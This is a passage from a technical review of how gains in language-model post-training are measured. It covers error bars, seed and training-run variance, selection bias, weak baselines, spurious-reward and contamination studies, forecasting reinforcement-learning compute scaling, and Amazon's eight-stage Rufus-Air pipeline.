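The last column is optimistic for models that sample their answers. Over two passes, a model that solves every question with probability 0.9 would get 18% of the questions right on one pass and wrong on the other, on average.

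The usual error bars are also too narrow on very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model solves all 30 AIME problems, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might miss some of the next 30.

### Questions, samples and seeds

Three kinds of luck affect a comparison. The test may happen to contain questions that suit one model, the sampler may happen to draw good answers, and the training run may happen to turn out well. More attempts per question reduce only the luck of the sampler. With $K$ attempts per question, the variance of a score in Miller's analysis is

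$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of solving a question, which varies between questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its answers to the same question.

Repeated attempts at a benchmark reduce only the variance that comes from sampling a model's answers. For example, two models could both score 90% on the 30 problems of AIME. If one solves every problem nine times out of ten, all its variance comes from sampling, and 16 attempts per problem cut its standard error from 5.5 points to 1.4. If the other always solves the same 27 problems and always fails the same three, its standard error stays at 5.5 however often it repeats the test, because the only uncertainty is whether it would do as well on another 30 problems. Real models lie in between. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread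 evenly from impossible to trivial, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts cuts it by more than two thirds.

| Remedy | Luck of the questions | Luck of the sampler | Luck of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | reduces | reduces | no effect |
| More attempts per question | no effect | reduces | no effect |
| Same questions for both models | reduces | no effect | no effect |
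| Retraining and re-evaluating with new seeds | no effect | reduces | reduces |

Extra questions reduce noise less when they resemble each other. The multilingual maths test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of 250 problems. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error nearly doubled.

Random sampling can change scores substantially. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster shifted them by up to 8. The group recommends at least ten runs on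 tests this small. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that in agent benchmarks, the environment and judge models add further randomness.

Training luck is the hardest to measure, because each new observation requires another training run. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated one reinforcement learning set-up with different seeds, and some runs improved while others got worse. This was an extreme case, since the rewards were random and one of the usual stabilising limits was off, but ordinary runs also depend on the order of the data and the random sampling of the model's attempts. Error bars computed from test questions leave out this variation because they describe only one checkpoint, so they can't support a claim about what happens when someone trains with the same recipe again.

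### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose a developer tries 20 changes, none of which has any effect, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. About half will seem to help. The highest of 20 random draws averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best change will seem to add about 3.7 points. If the developer does this five times, remeasuring the baseline each time, the measured gains will add up to nearly 19 points, but a fresh test would show no gain on average.

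Real candidates are not all worthless. If their true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the measurements have a standard error of $s$, the best estimate of a change's true effect is

$$\text{measured gain} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $s = 2$, only a fifth of the measured gain is real. The best of 20 candidates then has a measured gain of about 4.2 points and a real gain of about 0.8. If the effects simply add, five such picks have a measured total of 21 points and a real total of about 4. Halving the standard error to 1 point takes four times as many questions, but it lowers the measured total to 13 points and raises the real total to between 6 and 7.

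The search loops in the previous section can keep changes that only appear to help because of noise. The AutoTrainess agent ran 111 rounds and kept 7 changes. If none of its changes had had any effect, two or three would still have passed a threshold of two standard errors by chance.

A held-out test corrects the estimate because it wasn't used to choose the change. If the winning change was only lucky on the development set, its expected gain on new questions is zero. Olmo 3 used IFBench for this purpose. The protection weakens each time a team changes the recipe after seeing the held-out score, because the held-out set gradually becomes another development set.

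Reruns help too, but sampling new answers to the same questions exposes only changes that won through lucky samples. It takes new questions to expose a change that happens to suit those particular 30 problems, and new training runs to expose a checkpoint that came from an unusually good run.

The total gain from a stack of changes is also much easier to verify than the gain from each one. If five changes together raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, about 430 fresh questions per model are enough to detect the difference, even without pairing. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 13,500. A team can therefore know that its recipe works without knowing which of the five changes are responsible.

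### Published gains that shrank

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-evaluated published models on six maths benchmarks. They used the same software and hardware for all of them, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on the larger tests. Some of their results, with each starting model above the models trained from it:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
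|---|---|---|
| *R1-Distill 1.5B (start)* | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS2 (reinforcement learning) | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| STILL-3 (reinforcement learning) | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)* | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| LIMR (reinforcement learning) | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (start)* | 12.3 | 7.3 |
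| OpenThinker (supervised fine-tuning) | 30.5 | 26.0 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks almost entirely disappeared. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Either selection on an old test or memorised test questions would produce this pattern.

The verdict that STILL-3 brought no significant improvement seems slightly harsh. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a spread of about five points between single runs of each model, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, but its gain of 1.7 points on AIME 2025 is well within the noise.

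Fine-tuning on worked solutions held up much better than reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't quite fair to reinforcement learning, because OpenThinker was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. It also covers only small models and recipes from early 2025, which predate Olmo 3's reinforcement learning gains on IFBench.

Many of the original gains were also large because the starting scores were too low. Suppose a model correctly works out that 12 pens cost €8 but is marked wrong because the checker only accepts answers in a box and the model didn't draw one. Training the model to box its answers will raise the score without improving its arithmetic, and a clearer prompt could have done the same without any training.

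Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers for baseline scores that were too low. They compared each paper's starting scores with the model developers' official figures and with those in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the seven, the baseline was so far below the other measurements that the size of the improvement was unclear, and in quite a few the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model. The low baselines were usually caused by prompt format, answer parsing, temperature and limits on output length. Some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, which the trained models didn't get. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison partly unfair, but argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least help more than a few examples in the prompt.

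*Spurious Rewards* is one of the seven. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-focused base model from Alibaba, at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and reported a gain of 29.1 points from training with correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 14 points. This correction is rough because the two groups used different settings, but *Spurious Rewards* also has evidence that the lower baseline greatly understated what the model could already do. The model's score rose to 64.4% with no additional training when Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python.

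### Why random rewards raised scores

In the main experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues tested how much the reward matters by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varying only the rule for rewarding an attempt.

| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
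| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2024, they produced two thirds of the gain, 10.2 points compared with 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while results with the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness.

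Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits oversized updates. Without clipping, the rewards should cancel out, since they are as likely to favour a bad attempt as a good one. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by a fifth, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so random rewards lower it on average. Once the probability has fallen by a fifth, clipping blocks further decreases, so random rewards raise it on average. A token that starts at 0.85 can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, which would be a probability of 1.02. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often. For this model, that includes writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and 61% of those were correct, compared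 with 28% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that the updates helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. When they gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Its rate was 42% on AMC, 20% on AIME 2024 and zero on AIME 2025. They then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

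The completion test is strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination explains the gains from random rewards, because Wu and colleagues also changed the type of problem and the reward. They used chains of arithmetic instead of competition problems, and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gives partial credit for close answers.

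Later replies have not settled the matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small for a model to learn from directly, though it does make the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. The Llama gains are the stronger evidence, since QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, but they conflict with Shao's and Wu's results. Chen and Li's team also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

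*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further and replaces the questions with strings of random tokens. It describes training an OLMo 2 checkpoint on these strings with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. The paper attributes this to prompts eliciting useful behaviour, which some of the random updates can then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the cause still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, but it reads them as agreeing that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

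Even without knowing the cause, a developer can control for this effect by repeating the training with random rewards. In the MATH-500 experiment, correct rewards beat this control by 7.7 points, which is a better measure of what the model learned from the correct rewards than the full 29.1-point gain. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing on several model families, since a method that works only on Qwen may depend on something peculiar to Qwen's pretraining.

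### Screening for contamination

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an Amazon team screened 9.01 million fine-tuning examples from public datasets for benchmark questions. The team took about 20 eight-word phrases from each question in ten benchmarks, which covered agent tasks, coding, instruction following and expert knowledge, and searched for them in the training text. They dropped any example that contained at least half of one question's phrases. This removed 3,529 examples, 3,321 of them from a single synthetic dataset that overlapped with Terminal-Bench.

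People still had to check the matches, because nearly all of them can be harmless when the shared text is boilerplate. The search flagged 11,874 examples for SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, but the matches came from standard testing code in a single task, so the team kept the examples.

For mathematics and science questions, which leak more easily, the team searched for every eight-word phrase rather than a sample. They also used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then read the closest matches by hand. The phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs of training example and test question, and the embedding search found another 42 that it had missed. Most were AIME 2024 problems, copied or lightly reformatted.

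The pens question could be reworded as "A pack of three pens is €2. Find the price of a dozen," which shares no run of eight words with the original. An embedding search will probably catch that version, but it may miss a translation or a problem with the same solution and a different story. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples in all, including borderline cases, and say their checks can't rule out all leakage.

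Screening post-training data also doesn't address test questions that the base model saw in pretraining. The Rufus-Air team started from a public base model and used it unchanged. Teams in this position can run a completion test like that of Wu and colleagues, but it only detects text the model can reproduce, so it will miss a problem whose solution the model has partly memorized. Questions written after the base model's training data was collected are safer, and so are new questions generated by a program. However, new contest problems arrive only in small numbers, so scores on them tend to be noisier.

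### What should accompany a claimed gain

Hochlehnert and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both ask for published model outputs, so that others can recompute the scores. Together with Miller's advice on pairing and the problem of selection, this suggests a minimum for anyone who claims that a change adds two points:

- The developer ran the baseline with the same code and output limit as the new model, gave it the prompt and sampling settings that suit it best, and explained any gap from published scores.
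- The result is a paired difference with a standard error, alongside the number of questions and attempts. On a test of 30 problems, that means at least ten runs.
- Both recipes went through training more than once, or the developer says plainly that the gain comes from a single run.
- The developer states how many candidates competed, and the reported gain comes from questions that played no part in choosing the winner.
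- At least one test is newer than the base model, and the developer describes how the team screened the training data and what it removed.
- For a new reward or reinforcement learning method, there is a result on a second model family and a control with random rewards.

Repeating the training is the most expensive check, and few teams can afford it at full size. The others can repeat the comparison on a smaller model or with shorter runs. This gives an estimate of how much results vary by chance between training runs, but it doesn't show whether the gain will hold in the full run.

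## Testing whether an improvement survives more compute

A change that passes all of these checks may still be the wrong one to keep, because a gain that is real in a two-day test run can vanish or become a loss when a developer trains for ten times as long. The Olmo 3 team compared its reinforcement learning datasets in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps, and few teams have the compute to run much longer tests for each candidate. They need a way to predict the result of a long run from a short one.

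Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The researchers fit a curve to the early part of each run and compare recipes by the scores the curves predict with more compute, instead of by the scores reached so far.

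### A curve with a ceiling

The curve describes the pass rate $R_C$ after $C$ GPU-hours of reinforcement learning:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. A run makes a fraction $f$ of its gain by the time it has used

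$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}.$$

With $B = 1.5$, a run makes 10% of its gain by 0.23 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% by 4.3 times $C_{\text{mid}}$. With $B = 2$, it reaches those points at one third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. $A$ sets how good the model can get, while $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ set how quickly it approaches that limit as compute increases.

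One recipe can improve faster than another but have a lower asymptote. Suppose two recipes both start at 0.30 and have $B = 1.5$. The fast one has $A = 0.52$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 1{,}000$, and the slow one has $A = 0.61$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}500$.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
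| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The fast recipe leads by five points at 1,000 hours but trails by seven at 16,000, so a developer who stopped both runs at 1,000 hours would pick the wrong recipe for the longer run. The curves cross at about 3,400 hours. At 4,000 hours the slow recipe leads by only one point, which most evaluations would miss, but the fast recipe has already nearly stopped improving while the slow one is still gaining.

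### From short tests to a 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues started from a model with 8 billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They held out 1,000 of about 53,000 maths problems and trained the model on the rest. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on the held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. Their baseline resembled GRPO without the KL penalty.

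In the first stage, the researchers changed one thing at a time and trained for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, about two days on their 80 GPUs. They couldn't train much longer because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its attempts were reaching the length limit. Some of the changes delayed the instability, to about 6,000 GPU-hours with a more precise output layer and 7,000 with a different loss function. These changes are more valuable than their scores at 3,500 GPU-hours indicate, because they make longer runs possible.

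They then combined the best choices, all from earlier work, into one recipe called ScaleRL. To test whether each part still helped, they ran leave-one-out tests, reverting one part at a time to its baseline version and retraining for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run and checked its forecast against the second 8,000. Finally, they trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours, again forecasting the second half from the first.

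The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate rises fast and doesn't yet follow the curve. The predicted asymptote also depends on the choice of formula. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, $A - D/C^B$. A power law fitted to hours 1,500 to 50,000 of the 100,000-hour run predicted an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 with either starting point, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

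### What raised the asymptote and what only saved time

The first-stage tests found several changes that seemed to raise the asymptote:

| Change to the baseline | Effect in the first tests |
|---|---|
| Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision | asymptote up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| CISPO or GSPO loss in place of DAPO | much higher asymptote |
| Sending new weights to the generator in the middle of its attempts (PipelineRL) | much faster, asymptote similar or slightly higher |
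| Counting only groups with mixed rewards in the batch | higher asymptote |
| Retiring questions once the model solves 90% of attempts | higher asymptote |
| Averaging the loss over each question's attempts together | highest asymptote of three options |
| Dividing advantages by the spread of the whole batch | no clear difference |

DAPO, GSPO and CISPO are variants of the GRPO loss that limit oversized updates in different ways. DAPO's asymptote rose as the team loosened the limit, then fell as they loosened it further. CISPO gave about the same result over a wide range of limits. GSPO scored almost as well, but several GSPO runs collapsed partway through, so the team chose CISPO.

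The paper's main text describes PipelineRL as reaching a similar asymptote much sooner, but the appendix lists it among the few choices that change the asymptote. The evidence for the speed gain is better, because undoing the switch to PipelineRL in the finished recipe changed the asymptote by no more than the margin of error.

A second group of changes raised the asymptote but slowed the climb. Khatri and colleagues tested these on the finished recipe:

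| Version of ScaleRL | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch of 768, about 14,000 tokens per attempt) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| About 32,000 tokens per attempt | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout in place of the 8B model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token, outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

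The larger batch is a real example of crossing curves. If the starting pass rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted values imply that the curves cross somewhere between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. On the validation problems, the smaller batch is therefore the better choice for a final run of 16,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch is better for one of 100,000.

### When the parts come together

Two changes that had looked important in the first-stage tests mattered little in the leave-one-out tests. The 32-bit output layer had added 0.09 to the asymptote of the early baseline, far more than any plausible error in the fit, but removing it from the finished 8B recipe made little difference. Going back from CISPO to DAPO also barely changed the asymptote, though the switch to CISPO had looked like a large gain at first. All the leave-one-out runs had asymptotes within 0.02 of each other.

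This is probably because the two changes fix overlapping problems. Higher precision in the output layer shrinks the numerical mismatch between the generator and the trainer. In the earlier example, the ratio of their probabilities for a token was 1.2 before training had changed anything. That is already the limit under a GRPO-style loss with a 20% clipping range. If the ratio were any higher, a token from a successful attempt would drop out of the update. CISPO instead keeps the token and caps its weight, at a much higher value. A recipe with CISPO can therefore tolerate numerical errors that would damage one with DAPO. Khatri and colleagues say only that the precision fix brings large gains with GRPO- and DAPO-style losses because it reduces numerical instability, so the rest of this explanation is an inference.

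It follows that gains from separate tests can't simply be added. The finished recipe has a fitted asymptote of 0.61, the same value that the early baseline reached with the precision fix alone. If the benefits of the new loss and the filtering had come on top of that, the total would have been well above 0.61. (The early figure comes from shorter, less stable runs, so the exact match may be luck.)

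Leave-one-out tests have the opposite weakness. When the team removed either the precision fix or CISPO, the other was still in place. Two changes that compensate for each other will both look dispensable in such a test, even if removing both would bring back most of the original fault. Khatri and colleagues report no run on the finished recipe with both removed. Working out how much each change contributes requires testing combinations, and at 16,000 hours per test, the total compute grows quickly.

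They kept the 32-bit precision fix anyway, and in a test on Llama 4 Scout the recipe did better with it than without it. A team that had dropped the fix because it looked useless in the 8B tests would have had worse results on the larger model.

Most of the parts still improved efficiency. To compare speeds, the team refitted all the leave-one-out runs with one shared asymptote. The full recipe then had $B = 2.01$, and the version with DAPO had $B = 1.77$. If both reach the halfway point with the same compute, the DAPO version needs about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain. That saving is modest, but savings from several parts can add up over a long run.

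This also complicates any fixed list of what raises the asymptote. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adopts the split between asymptote and efficiency, though it treats the equations as "a reading device rather than a universal law". It lists data, checker quality and model architecture as mainly affecting the asymptote, and loss design, sampling and data order as mainly affecting efficiency. That matches the leave-one-out tests better than the first-stage ones, where the choice of loss had a large effect on the asymptote. Apparently, a poor loss can keep a weak recipe well below what its data and model would allow, but a better loss no longer matters once another change has removed that limit.

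The margin of 0.02 comes from three runs of ScaleRL, whose fitted asymptotes varied by up to 0.015 either way. Repeating the run is a strength, since most published work doesn't, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. All three also used the stable, finished recipe, whereas the early baseline runs were shorter and less stable, so their asymptotes are probably less certain. The 0.09 gain from higher precision is large enough to trust, but a first-stage difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance.

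$B$ is even less certain. Khatri and colleagues say that its error is hard to estimate. On the 100,000-hour run, their value for $B$ ranged from 1.56 to 1.70 depending on which hours they included. $B$ and $A$ also trade off in a fit, because a curve with a lower asymptote and a steeper climb can pass close to the same points. The difference between 2.01 and 1.77 is larger than the 0.14 spread on the 100,000-hour run, but it comes from only two runs.

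### How much the forecasts prove

The 100,000-hour run closely followed the curve fitted to its first half, but this was an easy test because the curve was already nearly flat by then. With the fitted values and a starting pass rate of 0.30, the formula gives 0.621 at 50,000 hours and 0.637 at 100,000. A prediction of no change after 50,000 hours would have been wrong by less than two points. For the standard recipe, the forecasts from 8,000 to 16,000 hours also cover a rise of about two points.

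The forecast did rule out some alternatives. The same curve rises by about 4.4 points between 25,000 and 50,000 hours, and a developer who expected an equal gain from the next doubling would have been clearly too optimistic. The run also stayed stable throughout, which many recipes fail to do. But a short test requires forecasting where a curve will flatten, which is much harder than forecasting its last few points once it has started to flatten.

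The difficulty is partly mathematical. When a run has made a fraction $f$ of its gain, its slope against the logarithm of compute is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,f(1-f).$$

A short stretch of the curve shows its level and slope, but the formula has three unknowns even if the starting pass rate is known, so fitting it also requires measuring how the curve bends. For example, the fast recipe from the first table has an asymptote of 0.52. A curve with $A = 0.80$, $B = 0.96$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 3{,}730$ stays within half a point of it from 700 to 1,500 GPU-hours, which is too close for any realistic evaluation to distinguish them over that range. By 16,000 hours, that curve has reached 0.70 and the fast recipe 0.52.

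Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that the asymptote can't be identified reliably unless runs last long enough to level off. Most of their runs didn't, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to play chess, and varied both the pretraining and the amount of reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A 1B language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A curve fitted on one base model is therefore a poor guide to the next one, even if the recipe stays the same.

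Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on maths and once on maths with some coding problems, fitted both formulas up to step 200, and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Within the fitted range, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the sigmoid more closely. They also used a simplified model of how training shifts a model between strategies to show that both formulas approximate the true curve well over a limited range. A close fit on the early part of a run is therefore no evidence that the asymptote is right.

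*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a more favourable result from applying the same sigmoid to a system that generates its own practice problems. The fits stayed stable when up to 30% of the final data was removed, and the fitted asymptote varied by 1.1%. The measure is the cumulative share of training problems solved, which is smoother than an ordinary pass rate because solved problems stay counted. The paper still presents the fitted asymptote as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement for them.

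### Attempts per question

The batch-size result suggests that some settings should change with the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this for the number of attempts at each question, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three base models. They write the total number of attempts in a run as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each update, $n$ the number of attempts per problem and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and about a million attempts in total, a developer can make 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or only 64 updates with 512.

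Runs with few attempts per problem improved faster at first but then plateaued, and runs with more attempts overtook them. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the limit was about 512 attempts, and using as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, the limit was lower. A developer who compared 8 attempts with 128 in a short run could easily reject the setting that would do better in a long run.

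On the easier problems, larger groups mainly made the model more reliable, raising the share it solved in all four of four attempts. On the harder ones, they mainly raised the share it solved in at least one of four. This fits the earlier arithmetic on groups without a signal. At a solve rate of 1%, going from 8 attempts per group to 128 cuts the share of groups with no success from 92% to 28%. But some hard problems stay unsolved whatever the group size, and large groups waste a lot of compute on them, which is probably why the best group size was smaller for the harder set.

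Cheng, Xie and colleagues also point to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. After training with small groups, pass rates were near zero on some problems that the model had often solved at the start. Larger groups spread the progress more evenly. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts per problem stopped rising at 256, and runs with 512 attempts overfitted.

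Khatri and colleagues had found almost no effect when they varied the number of attempts from 8 to 32. That is compatible with the *IsoCompute Playbook* result, because they tested a much narrower range than its 8 to 2,048 and kept the total batch fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems. The *IsoCompute Playbook* results are clearer for the easier set, where changing the number of attempts moved the validation score by 9.2% and changing the number of problems per update moved it by 1.9%. On the harder set, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. The validation sets had 300 problems with four attempts at each, so sampling noise alone can produce a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and the trend on the harder set isn't far above that.

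Even the usefulness of the stabilising terms in the loss depended on the problems. A KL penalty combined with a bonus for varied output gave the best results on the easier set but destabilised training on the harder one, where the team left both out. An ablation on a single dataset could therefore have supported either keeping or dropping these terms, depending on the dataset.

### Other tasks and less stable runs

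Khatri and colleagues measured nearly everything on held-out problems from the same collection they trained on. This produces smooth curves, but developers usually care about other tests. Runs with smaller batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising. Larger batches, longer attempts and larger models all seemed to help more on outside tests, and the 100,000-hour run kept improving on AIME 2024.

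The work is also mostly about mathematics. One run on maths and code together gave a predictable curve for each, with a similar asymptote for maths as before. Khatri and colleagues leave agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, to future work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts on other domains and found that maths scores stayed close to the fitted curves, while coding and planning scores often departed from them. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a game-playing agent's average return didn't rise smoothly with compute, so it used a rating like the one in chess to get a predictable trend.

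Forecasts are also much worse for runs that nobody selected for stability. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 150 reinforcement learning runs from more than twenty public projects and gave forecasters the first 20% of each. On their skill scale, repeating the last observed value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The best curve-fitting method in their main comparison scored 0.13. Claude Opus 5, which also saw the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code, scored 0.43, or 0.33 without the description and code. This task was harder than the one in the ScaleRL study, where forecasts used half of each run and the recipe was already stable, but it is closer to what a developer faces with a new idea.

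The forecasts didn't help with the decision that matters most here, which is choosing which reinforcement learning runs in a sweep to continue. When the team used them for this, the results were no better than continuing the runs that were already ahead. No method could reliably spot a run that was going to fail, either. Even when a failure was only 2% of the training budget away, the best language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one in about 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A developer can watch for some warning signs, such as the share of attempts that hit the length limit, which in the ScaleRL study usually destabilised training once it reached 10 to 15%. But for a recipe without a record of stable runs, the only dependable test so far is to train the leading candidates for longer.

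## Stacking stages in sequence

A recipe that did well in its own tests can do worse in a full pipeline, either because an earlier stage left the model in an unsuitable state or because a later stage undoes the gain.

Chang and colleagues document one such pipeline from start to finish in their September 2026 paper on Amazon's Rufus-Air. They trained the model in eight stages, starting from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token.

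### Eight stages on one base model

The pipeline began with SFT on the 9 million examples that the team had screened for test questions, which came from 17 public datasets. Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed, three of which trained the model as an agent. The table lists the benchmarks each of the seven stages was meant to improve.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before and after the stage | Finished model |
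|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | answer checkers | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 → 73.5 (+5.3) | 75.6 |
| Coding | unit tests | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 68.6 → 75.9 (+7.3) | 76.4* |
| Instruction following | code checks and a judge model | IFBench | 63.8 → 77.8 (+14.0) | 76.9 |
| | | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 → 55.8 (+24.7) | 65.8 |
| General agent | final state of a database | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 35.0 → 42.8 (+7.8) | 45.3 |
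| | | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 → 83.8 (+9.8) | 85.3* |
| Coding agent | test suites | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 → 67.8 (+2.2) | 65.6 |
| | | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 → 40.2 (+1.4) | 42.7 |
| Search agent | judge model | BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 34.2 → 37.2 (+3.0) | 37.1 |
| | | Seal-0 (conflicting search results) | 48.6 → 54.0 (+5.4) | 51.4 |
| RLHF | reward model | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1 → 89.1 (+6.0) | 89.1 |
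| | | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 → 53.0 (+14.4) | 53.0 |

*These scores come from a different evaluation set-up and aren't directly comparable with the stage scores.

SFT produced much of the improvement before any reinforcement learning. The SFT checkpoint scored 57.8 on IFBench and 90.8 on AIME 2025. GLM-4.5-Air, the official post-trained version of the same base model, scores 33.6 and 84.2, although its training included reinforcement learning. The SFT checkpoint trailed it on GPQA, 68.2 to 73.9.

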